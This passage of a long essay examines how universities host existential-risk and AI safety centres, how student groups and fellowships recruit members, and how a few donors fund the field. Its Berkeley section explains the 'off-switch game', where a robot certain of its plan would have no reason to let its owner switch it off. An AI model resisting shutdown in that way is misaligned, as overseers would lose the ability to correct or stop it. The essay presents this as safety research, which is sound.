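In November 2023 Cambridge combined both centres with a third, which builds AI systems, to form the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* places the institute in the School of Arts and Humanities and quotes the vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, as saying it showed that Cambridge was "rising to this challenge" of keeping technology from overwhelming people. The university was now using the founders' centre to add to its reputation, which they had asked to share eleven years earlier.

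The Institute for Technology and Humanity lists both centres as active in 2026. Its *People* page has 53 entries, including associate and assistant professors, research fellows and administrators. The institute also teaches master's and doctoral students, who pay fees and expect to finish their degrees, which gives the university a reason to keep the institute when a grant ends. University of Cambridge's *Humanising Our Digital Futures* places the three centres within a wider strand of research and includes the long-term development of its programmes among the aims.

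The centres' funding looks less secure than their place in the university. The Leverhulme grant was for ten years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected research posts to begin in April 2017, so the grant should run out by about 2027. The Leverhulme centre has nevertheless appointed a new executive director, Rachel Adams, who also runs a separate AI governance organisation (*Dr Rachel Adams*, a notice from the Institute for Technology and Humanity).

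The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has needed a donor's help to employ its director. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant that helped to fund a five-year post for a director, whom the centre could not otherwise have recruited. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the donor already had ties to the centre. The historian Matthew Connelly took the post in July 2023. The political scientist S. M. Amadae became director in March 2025, according to Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to control catastrophic risks.

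The centre produced 24 publications in 2022, some of them in *Nature* and other leading journals. Two of the best known were about extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions, which established sciences already study. In *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*, the University of Cambridge publicised in May 2026 an open course on nuclear weapons that it had helped to launch. The centre still says it is dedicated to risks of extinction and civilisational collapse, but much of its work would be familiar to geologists or Cold War historians.

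The Leverhulme centre has moved further from its origins. In 2023 its associate director, Dorian Peters, described colleagues working on subjects from justice and discrimination to theories of mind. She was designing technology to protect people's wellbeing. This work fits the public description of 2015, but the long-term safety of AI is no longer clearly the main focus.

### Berkeley: a centre inside computer science

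According to Open Philanthropy (2016), Stuart Russell did not plan to announce a centre at Berkeley without substantial new funding. He had about $2.1 million from three other funders, but had already allocated most of it. Open Philanthropy then recommended $5.55 million over five years, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in August 2016.

Russell is a professor of computer science and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on AI. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make research on those dangers an accepted part of computer science. But it gave only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. The approval of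 just one technical adviser to Open Philanthropy was enough to meet the reputation test.

The centre belongs to the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and its leading members at Berkeley were already professors in the lab or in psychology. Unlike Oxford's philosophers, the host did not have to judge many newcomers from other disciplines. If the donations stopped, the centre would shrink but the professors would keep their jobs. Some support comes from outside the university's payroll. CHAI's web page *Our People* says that a separate organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, employs Russell's assistant.

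Russell (2020), in *Progress Report 2020*, describes the usual way of building AI as giving a machine a fixed objective, which people may specify badly. Russell and his colleagues propose machines that try to satisfy people's preferences without being certain what those preferences are, and that learn about them from people's behaviour.

Their 2017 paper "The off-switch game" shows why the uncertainty matters. For illustration, suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits, and the owner knows whether the plan is good and switches the robot off only if the plan would hurt her, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so the robot does best by leaving the switch to her.

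This depends on the robot being unsure that the plan is good. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting and would have no reason to let her switch it off. Russell acknowledges that a machine could wrongly become certain, so the paper solves only part of the problem. Still, like Armstrong and Orseau's paper from the year before, it gives computer scientists something they can calculate.

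### How computer scientists and journalists received it

Russell wanted these ideas to become normal in AI research rather than stay in what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". The centre sent most of its papers to the most selective AI conferences. It listed "legitimacy building" as a goal and pursued it by saying openly in papers and talks that it wanted to reduce the risks from AI. At Oxford, by contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute had made its public descriptions blander.

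Russell could also add his argument to his textbook, which lecturers already set, so he didn't have to persuade them to adopt a new text, as movements normally must. The fourth edition, in 2020, explained the risks of fixed objectives and the proposed alternative. By the centre's count, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used the book.

His standing clearly mattered to some readers. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wrote that *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers, had converted him to Russell's concerns. "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI," he added. This is boundary-work in the subject's favour, since it separates the warning from the outsiders who had been giving it for years. But the centre chose which praise to reprint, and the book also had help from Open Philanthropy, which recommended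 $17,000 for a publicity firm to promote it.

The conference papers are better evidence that the centre's work could be accepted without the help of Russell's reputation. ICLR was using double-blind review when it accepted papers from the centre for its 2019 and 2020 conferences, and Russell was not an author of the 2019 paper. Reviewers may have guessed where the papers came from, because computer scientists often post drafts online, but his fame is unlikely to explain all of the centre's acceptances.

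A result in logic suggests what a university can add. It concerns two computer programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Researchers at MIRI conjectured that programs with limited computing power could cooperate this way despite the apparent endless regress. Russell says it was difficult to make the argument rigorous enough for peer review. Andrew Critch began the proof at MIRI, took it through peer review after joining the Berkeley centre, and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Because he worked on it in both places, the difference can't be explained by Berkeley having cleverer staff. Berkeley may have given him more reason to finish an academic paper, although he might have finished it anyway.

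Other computer science departments hired people the centre had trained or worked with. By 2020 Stanford and Princeton had appointed two of them as assistant professors, and MIT had hired a third, Dylan Hadfield-Menell. As far as the centre knew, he was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university after a job talk focused on AI with the wrong objectives. MIT could have given that post to someone in another speciality, so his appointment is stronger evidence that the subject was accepted than a centre funded by a donor.

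Journalists were less consistent. Carmichael's *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse* counted Berkeley among a "growing list of reputable institutions" working on the problem, but its headline resembled those of other stories about killer robots. Khan's *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016) grouped the centre with a new one at the University of Southern California and presented both as studying how AI could help people.

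The centre's home in computer science and Russell's standing probably improved its reception among computer scientists, though most of the evidence comes from the centre itself. It is much harder to tell which of the two mattered more. Russell would have been famous in any department, and by 2016 *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico meeting had already made AI researchers more willing to discuss the subject. A centre inside computer science with an unknown director would be a useful comparison.

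### Berkeley's output and money

The centre kept producing ordinary academic work. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) counts 32 papers by its student researchers in twelve months. In one project, researchers beat Go programs that play far better than any human, using a simple strategy that a human opponent would not fall for. Other people can check this result by repeating the games, which they can't do with most claims about future machines. In October 2022, 51 people took part in the centre's first government-funded workshop, supported by the US National Science Foundation.

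Private donors have nevertheless paid for most of its work. By June 2022 the centre had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, and less than $1 million from two smaller funders close to effective altruism. The largest award was a five-year renewal in January 2021, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) puts at $11.96 million. That is about $2.4 million a year, roughly a third of the $7 million a year that Russell once thought the centre could use.

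The five-year period that began in January 2021 ended in January 2026, but the centre was still active that summer. It planned to invite about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop in June, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). Thirty people had attended in 2017. The subjects ranged from mathematical proofs about software to AI ethics and government policy.

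### Stanford: a course that became a symposium

At Stanford, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". They launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative with a group of students on 15 May 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. The initiative offered undergraduates summer research projects and held talks and discussions. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* places it within Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, where researchers already studied nuclear weapons and other threats.

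Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million over two years, mainly for student education. Its grant notice, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, lists fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and support for faculty. This design was cheaper than Berkeley's because the professors already had jobs, the course already existed, and an undergraduate research project needs far less money than a research post.

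The initiative still exists, but its emphasis seems to have changed. The website that hosts Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* (2024) features undergraduate fellowship projects from the summers of 2020 and 2021. Its more recent entries are mostly conferences and symposia, one for each year from 2023 to 2026. The yearly meeting is now the most visible activity, though student research may have continued without being added to the site.

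The 2026 meeting was a one-day event on emerging technologies. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative chose Russell as the opening speaker and invited specialists in nuclear weapons, defence against biological attacks, energy and AI policy. Many worked at its host centre, at RAND or in national security. Students had a poster session over lunch. The publications have moved in a similar direction. Luby's research group, the Luby Lab, lists 2024 papers on whether language models might escalate military crises and why armed forces can't trust AI, alongside more general work on how one disaster might cause another.

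An established security centre can easily find speakers for such a programme, and people there already consider nuclear war a serious subject. The host may therefore have made the initiative easier to keep and also drawn it towards the host's own interests. But the 2020 grant was for two years, so a change in funding could explain the shift just as well.

### Toronto: philosophers again

The University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative is also based in a philosophy department. Weinberg announced it in the same October 2026 post as the LSE group. Its director, the philosopher Andrew Lee, plans to study what consciousness in a machine would consist of, how anyone could detect it, whether a conscious machine's experiences might be good or bad, and what people would owe such a machine. The initiative does not assume that any present or future system is conscious.

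This subject is narrower than the future of humanity and close to the department's own discipline. Philosophers can judge the work against a large existing literature on consciousness and moral status. The core team includes Karina Vold, Gwen Bradford and Christian Tarsney, formerly of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. A large grant from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on longtermist giving, pays for the work. Oxford's philosophers also used outside money for both of their institutes.

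### What so few cases can establish

The four older centres were all still open in 2026, whereas both Oxford institutes had closed. Even a few cases can rule out some general explanations for this difference. A famous university can host a centre with "existential risk" in its name for more than a decade. A centre can rely heavily on money from effective altruism, as Berkeley's has, without losing its host. A respected founder from the host's own discipline is not enough to keep a centre open, since the Global Priorities Institute had one in Greaves and still closed.

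These cases can't show what kept the centres at Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford open, because those universities differ from Oxford in many ways at once. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the centre teaches a degree or whether its founder already held a chair, were each decided by a separate coin toss at each university. Each feature would have a one in eight chance of distinguishing Oxford from all three others. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%, even if none of them affected survival. Counting six centres instead of four universities would add little evidence, because the two Oxford institutes shared a faculty and the two Cambridge centres share an institute.

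The choice of cases makes this worse, because a centre that never found a host, or closed after a year, is unlikely to be famous enough to appear in such a comparison. Toronto and LSE will eventually provide two more examples of groups hosted by philosophers, but both are starting much smaller than the Future of Humanity Institute became. Their survival would therefore not show that size was irrelevant at Oxford.

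A centre's survival is also only a rough measure of a movement's success. The Leverhulme centre now spends much of its effort on questions that would interest scholars who are not worried about superintelligence, and Stanford's initiative has come to resemble a security conference. Supporters of the original aims could reasonably prefer an institute that pursued them for 18 years and then closed.

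It may be too early to say that any of these centres will last. The Future of Humanity Institute was still growing in 2019, when it was 14 years old, about as old as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is now.

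## How universities supply a movement with members

A research centre can hire people who already care about its subject, but somebody has to interest them first. Student groups do much of this. They cost far less than a centre, and no department has to approve of their ideas. They also give members a place to spend time with possible recruits, which Frickel and Gross thought a movement needed.

### From a dining hall to a job

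When Gabriel Wu started at Harvard, someone gave him a copy of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Harvard had no formal AI safety group then, but seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, and he joined them. They urged him to apply for workshops and internships outside the university. He later ran the group, and he now works at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His story comes from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member who admits to cherry-picking the examples to some extent.

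People reach the movement in many ways, but students often pass through these stages:

| Stage | What the university provides | What outside organisations provide |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | New students every year, club fairs, mailing lists, rooms | Books, websites, money and advice for organisers |
| Reading group or course | Rooms and company, occasionally a lecturer and course credit | Reading lists, online courses, grants for new courses |
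| Research fellowship | Long vacations | Mentors, stipends, housing, computing |
| Doctorate or job | Supervisors, laboratories, a recognised degree | Scholarships, jobs at nonprofits and AI companies |

At first, a university's main contribution to a movement is its students, many of whom are ambitious and haven't yet chosen a career. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a group at the University of Virginia, invited students to a dinner meeting on 26 August 2026 and gave them until 6 September to apply for its introductory "fellowships" in AI safety and AI policy. Student groups often use "fellowship" to mean a few weeks of guided reading and discussion. The university also hosts the group's mailing list.

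Members of reading groups sometimes arrive without having done the reading. In *AI Safety University Organizing*, one group's organisers say they now split each session in two, giving those members a short summary while the others discuss open questions. One of the group's regulars was a physics professor who came to learn how to reduce bias in her research.

Courses that count towards a degree, like Stanford's "Preventing Human Extinction", seem to bring in fewer people. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) covers 217 people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers mostly already knew and thought likely to do valuable longtermist work. Only about 4% had first met the movement's ideas in a class, nearly always a philosophy class. Open Philanthropy has offered grants to develop new courses, so it evidently thought there was room for more.

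Research fellowships mostly take place outside universities. Stanford students started MATS, a training programme in AI safety research, under the name of the university's Existential Risks Initiative. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each intake, which is far more attention than a university could give most undergraduates. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows would receive housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks and $12,000 worth of computing. They could work in Berkeley, London or remotely, with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and the British government.

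Sandberg writes that many people wanted jobs at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but that applicants often had narrow interests and little wish to connect their research with anyone else's. In 2018 the institute therefore started its Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years to learn and contribute.

The institute also began to fund Oxford doctoral students that year, in subjects from law and engineering to clinical medicine and zoology. Oxford provided the supervisors and the degree, while the institute provided money and a community. This avoided one of the institute's problems with its host, because a zoologist could take part without being appointed by the philosophy faculty. The faculty's hiring freeze later broke up the group of junior researchers. Sandberg says they have gone on to great things, but there seems to be no published count of where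 they went.

### What members say brought them in

About 2,000 people answered effective altruism's community survey in 2024. The most common ways of first hearing about the movement were a personal contact (17.9%) and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice (15.8%). Only about 8% first heard of it from a local or university group. But 31% said a group was important in getting them involved, so groups seem to be better at keeping people interested than at introducing them to the movement.

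The survey also suggests that universities aren't the only way into the movement. Half the respondents were 24 or older when they first got involved, and most people have finished a first degree by that age. Undergraduates made up 9.4% of respondents, down from 17.7% in 2020.

Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university they had attended, about 30% had been to one ranked in the world's top 25. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were the most common. Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the movement. About 40% fewer people took part than in 2022, so changes over time may partly reflect who chose to respond.

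Funders have asked narrower sets of people about their careers. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, respondents named effective altruism groups among their few biggest influences more often than any other organisation, piece of writing or forum they were asked about. By Rose's main measure, university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the influence of all effective altruism groups.

Coefficient Giving repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four things that had mattered most to their careers:

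| Influence | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 3% |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2% |

Student clubs rank far above the two Oxford institutes in the survey, but that doesn't mean the clubs are more valuable. They can recruit with a book like Ord's *The Precipice* only because someone paid him to write it. Coefficient Giving also found some of its respondents through organisations that recruit people, and respondents knew which funder was asking. The answers mostly describe events from 2020 to 2022, and the Future of Humanity Institute couldn't hire for much of that period.

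More recent figures measure activity rather than influence. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% more people took part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025 than in 2024. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It said about 80% of its alumni worked directly on AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups.

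The 80% figure is hard to check from the alumni surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 72 alumni, or 46%, replied to a 2024 survey, and that 78% of them were working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS warns that the 123 replies to a newer survey, in late 2025, came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni.

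### Why elite universities produce so many members

People who credit a university group with bringing them into a movement might have joined the movement without it. Suppose 100 members of a group go on to work on AI safety, and 60 of them would otherwise have found the subject online a year later and joined the field then. All 100 can honestly name the group as an influence, but it added only 40 people to the field.

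The group brought the other 60 in sooner. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months earlier. This matters for the funder's main argument that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the work nearly doubles their own contribution. If the friend would have arrived six months later anyway, the gain over a 40-year career is about an eightieth as large. People who expect the next few years to decide how AI turns out would value those six months more highly.

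Neel Nanda had read LessWrong at 14 and attended a summer programme connected with the movement before he went to Cambridge, so the student group there didn't introduce him to the ideas. But he expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". He credits friends from the group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships with changing his mind, and he now leads research at Google DeepMind.

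There are three plausible reasons why so many members come from a few famous universities. Groups there may persuade people to join. Funders may have put more or better groups there. Or the students may be people who would have joined wherever they studied.

The evidence for persuasion comes mainly from members' own accounts. In the 2020 survey, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for between 40 and 55% of the influence of all groups. But Rose points out that these groups were older than most, so they had had more time to influence people. Several respondents had also founded or run the groups they praised. And Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, partly on the advice of people in its own circles, who may have known more graduates of those four universities.

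*Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* gives some support to persuasion as an explanation. In this survey, only 7.4% of students had heard of effective altruism and could explain it accurately. Students can't join a movement they don't know about, although they might hear of it later. Agreement may not be enough to keep them involved. A commenter on the survey had found that most members of university clubs drift away, many after an in-depth course.

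Funders' choices affect where groups exist. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* records about $7.6 million for organisers at more than 100 universities between 2022 and 2025, including many universities that are not famous. The grants did not always result in a lasting AI safety group. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, list 36 American universities and colleges where they would like to start one. Nine of these, including Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, were also on Open Philanthropy's list. The earlier grants may have gone to effective altruism groups, or the groups may have folded when their organisers graduated. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that university groups can greatly increase the number of students entering the field, but can also "easily fall apart without strong organisers".

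The best sign that the students themselves matter comes from MIT. Its undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to appear in the 2020 survey, and Yale's rate was similar to MIT's. The rates at Harvard and Stanford were closer to those at Oxford and Cambridge. If groups were the main cause, the four universities with the most influential groups should have had the highest rates, but Rose named MIT as a place where groups could still have much more effect. However, MIT teaches mostly technical subjects, which Open Philanthropy's advisers may have been looking for, and its students can easily go to meetings at Harvard.

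### A comparison that would settle more

To test fairly whether university groups bring people into the field, researchers could take universities that have no group, help start one at some of them chosen at random, and leave the rest alone. Years later, they would count everyone from both sets of universities who had entered the field, including people who had no contact with a group. If the two counts were similar, most of those people would have entered the field anyway. Repeating the trial at less selective universities would show whether groups with the same support recruit fewer people there.

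Chin and Rodskog's 36 places would be enough for a small trial, with groups at 18 of them. If each place would normally produce one AI safety researcher in five years, and a group would raise this to two, the 18 places with groups would produce about 36 researchers and the other 18 would produce about 18. Chance alone would rarely create so large a gap. But if groups raised the number by only a quarter, the gap would be four or five researchers, which could easily be due to chance.

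Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Supporters who think the work is urgent would probably dislike leaving 18 universities alone for five years. Existing surveys can't replace a trial. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* refers to earlier work on whether the way people first hear of effective altruism predicts or drives how involved they become, but surveys of the movement reach people who joined and miss most of those who heard about it and walked away.

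MATS could run an easier test by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with those who narrowly got one. Each research stream used to select its own fellows, which would have made close calls hard to identify, but MATS switched to a central review of applications in summer 2026, which should help. Some rejected applicants do well anyway. Ryan Kidd, for example, applied unsuccessfully to the Future of Humanity Institute and now directs MATS.

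### Who gets in

One criticism is that recruiting through selective universities gives the movement members from a narrow range of social backgrounds. In the 2024 community survey, 69% of respondents were men and 75% were white. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 11.5% of respondents living in the United States were the first in their family to go to university, while 33% of American students in 2011–12 had parents who had never attended college. A movement that wants to speak for humanity's long-term interests should worry about this, since its members may overlook problems that people like them seldom have.

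The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because some respondents had studied abroad and the national share of first-generation students has been falling. Local and university groups may even make the movement more diverse. In 2024, 11.4% of women and 7.2% of men had first heard of effective altruism through such a group, with a similar difference between non-white and white respondents. Men were more likely than women to have come through blogs and podcasts. Chin and Rodskog's list also includes the historically Black Howard University and Spelman College, though most of the other institutions on it are selective too.

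### How early students commit

Outreach sometimes starts before university. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 British teenagers who had joined educational programmes and already knew of effective altruism. On average, respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had first heard of such ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age to do so.

That preference is weak evidence that early contact is good for teenagers in general. As Rose acknowledges, the survey mostly recorded success stories and missed people who had started on this path and left it. Someone who spent three years of university on the movement and regretted it would probably not have been invited to take the survey.

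In November 2026, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* reported accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism against the movement. Critics can cite the student groups as an example. Adam Kaufman made most of his close friends at Harvard through its AI safety group, and took time off from his degree to work at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, where he is now a researcher. A student whose friends and job both come from one movement could lose both by changing their mind about its ideas.

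Kaufman thinks that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused". Close friendships are also common in rowing clubs and student newspapers, which aren't usually called cults. Some of the advice students receive discourages early commitment. When Nanda spoke to 80,000 Hours, he concluded that he should stop trying to decide what to do for life and find out more. He then spent a year on three internships, one of which he describes as "kind of useless" in its effects on the world.

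### Clubs as recruiting channels

*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, a July 2023 *Washington Post* report reprinted by the *Anchorage Daily News*, described clubs that trained students in machine learning and helped them find jobs at AI start-ups or safety nonprofits. Gabriel Mukobi, who had helped organise Stanford's group the previous summer, wanted to make the university a centre for AI safety. He thought it lagged behind Berkeley, where younger staff studied alignment. Many of the student leaders compared advanced AI to the Manhattan Project.

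Mukobi told the Washington Post that AI safety seemed "really, really important". Responding to *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, Open Philanthropy staff said they were very excited by the groups they had funded, because AI and other new technologies could threaten billions of lives. Some organisers are open about recruiting. Chin and Rodskog call the most successful groups "talent pipelines".

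Banks and trading firms recruit on campuses too, and Nanda nearly took a job with one. Students who go to a bank's event know what the bank wants from them, but students who join a reading group may not know what its organisers want. The organisers who attracted the physics professor say they didn't emphasise catastrophic risks much at first and introduced them gradually through the reading. That could be ordinary good teaching, since few courses begin with their most alarming claim, but it also means that some people came expecting a different subject. The Virginia group is more direct and mentions existential risks on its home page.

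Critics can also ask what the recruits would have done otherwise. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* doubted that someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. The post concedes that recruiters can misrepresent ideas, put off potential sympathisers, or give influence to the wrong person, and it mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. Its author's personal judgement is that the benefits have been much larger. A few recruits also end up making AI more capable. Three alumni who answered the 2024 MATS survey said they did such work, two of them on training Anthropic's models.

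Paying student organisers makes their work more like corporate recruiting, because a student who invites a friend to a meeting may be earning money for it. Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to undergraduate organisers in January 2025, although graduate students could still apply. It referred effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism for funding, and later passed its support for AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that also trains their organisers. Open Philanthropy said that its view of the groups' value hadn't changed and that Kairos could give them more active help. Newcomers now have to look one step further to find out where the money comes from, unless the organisers tell them.

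## Whether donors buy academic credibility for their views

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of both Oxford institutes and of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and it paid many of the student organisers who recruited new members. Critics suspect that donors like this get more than research for their money. Put together, their argument is:

1. A few donors with settled views pay for most research on existential risk and AI safety.
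2. Their money influences which questions researchers ask and whom universities hire.
3. A university's name makes the results look independent of the donors.
4. The public therefore gives the donors' views more credit than they have earned.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Someone could accept that a few people pay for nearly everything and still think the researchers would have reached the same conclusions without them. Whether donors buy credibility also depends on how much credibility their views deserve, which no study of funding can settle.

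### How much of the money comes from a few people

Cremer and Kemp (2021) listed donors to existential risk research in a footnote to *Democratising Risk*. Both worked in the field at the time, Carla Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their list includes $10 million from Elon Musk to start the Future of Life Institute, and a $25 million AI safety programme there with support from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy's grants on risks from AI totalled $196 million, though not all of that concerned existential risk. Cremer and Kemp say the list is incomplete and give no total for the field, so each donor's share of the funding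 can't be calculated from it.

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and its main partner, Good Ventures, account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It also estimates that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on limiting climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That would put the AI safety total at roughly $450–750 million.

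Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, including grants to universities. Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. That spending is around $100 million a year over about two years, or 14 to 23% of the estimated total, which is a large share for one donor but well under half. The share could be considerably higher, because the $205 million may leave out grants from Coefficient Giving's other programmes.

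Counting donors can also overstate their variety. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 other people who give significant sums to AI safety, and offers to compile lists of grants for them. If they mostly follow its advice, they add money but few independent judgements. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders updated in November, says that many of its figures are best guesses and that the same money can appear twice when one funder gives through another.

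There seems to be no published total for universities alone, but some recent commitments give an idea of who pays:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $205m since January 2024 | Work on transformative AI, in universities and elsewhere |
| British government and partners | £15m at launch in 2025 | Research on AI alignment |
| OpenAI | $2m | A research network on AI and children |
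| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 to $1m per grant | Detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | Safety research on models anyone can download |

The British fund's money isn't all public, since its partners include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and his wife, Wendy. According to Ohio State's *Schmidt Sciences & Coefficient Giving*, Schmidt Sciences has also given three of the university's researchers $500,000 for work on AI safety. Transformer reports that American government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research.

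Much more money may be coming from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings. That is more than 50 times the 2024 estimate for AI safety, though donors may spend much of it on other causes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in late November that Anthropic had since listed its shares. He suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, also have a lot of money in AI.

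Critics may have to consider donors' financial interests as well as their views. A donor who owns shares in an AI company has little to gain from alarming the public about AI, so a financial interest wouldn't push research in only one direction. But it could make donors prefer research on building AI safely to research on whether to stop building it.

The donors' views are less settled than the critics assume. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to recognise that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it is now catching up with a smaller fund that noticed earlier. Cremer and Kemp give little evidence of what donors believe, mainly citing a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time.

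### Whether the money decides what researchers ask

Most of *Democratising Risk* concerns ideas, not money. Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. They object that few people hold all three views, and that the combination affects what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, a future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would.

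The approach often relies on expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth. By that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹, or 10 million lives. If the reduction were one in a trillion, it would be worth 10,000 lives. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the answer depends heavily on a guess.

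Cremer and Kemp also think these values influence policy advice. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord named AI as the greatest existential risk of the next century, but recommended research into safe AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. They suspect this is because advanced AI is central to the future that techno-utopians want.

To show how dominant the approach was, they counted 1,046 citations of two papers by Bostrom, compared with 24 for a paper proposing an alternative. They call this comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013 and the alternative in 2018, so his had much longer to collect citations, including from critics.

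*Democratising Risk* makes a good case that one set of assumptions was unusually influential and that some donors shared it. But as a conceptual critique, it can't show that the donors caused that influence. Bostrom had published his main arguments before Open Philanthropy existed. Donors are more likely to have chosen people who already agreed with them than to have changed anyone's mind.

That kind of selection can distort a field even if every researcher is honest. Suppose scholars in general are evenly divided on whether AI is the greatest danger to humanity, and ten from each side already study the question. A donor who thinks it is then pays for 40 more posts, and 32 go to people who agree. The researchers now split 42 to 18, so 70% share the donor's view, although nobody has changed their mind. Peer review would not correct this, because referees judge only the papers they receive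 and can't make up for those that went unwritten for lack of money.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges this kind of selection in policy work. It says some conservative groups might do helpful work on AI but "may not be a good fit" for Good Ventures. The evidence for academic research is mostly opinion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks research on the inner workings of neural networks became popular partly because of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. He may be right, but researchers also had scientific reasons for their interest.

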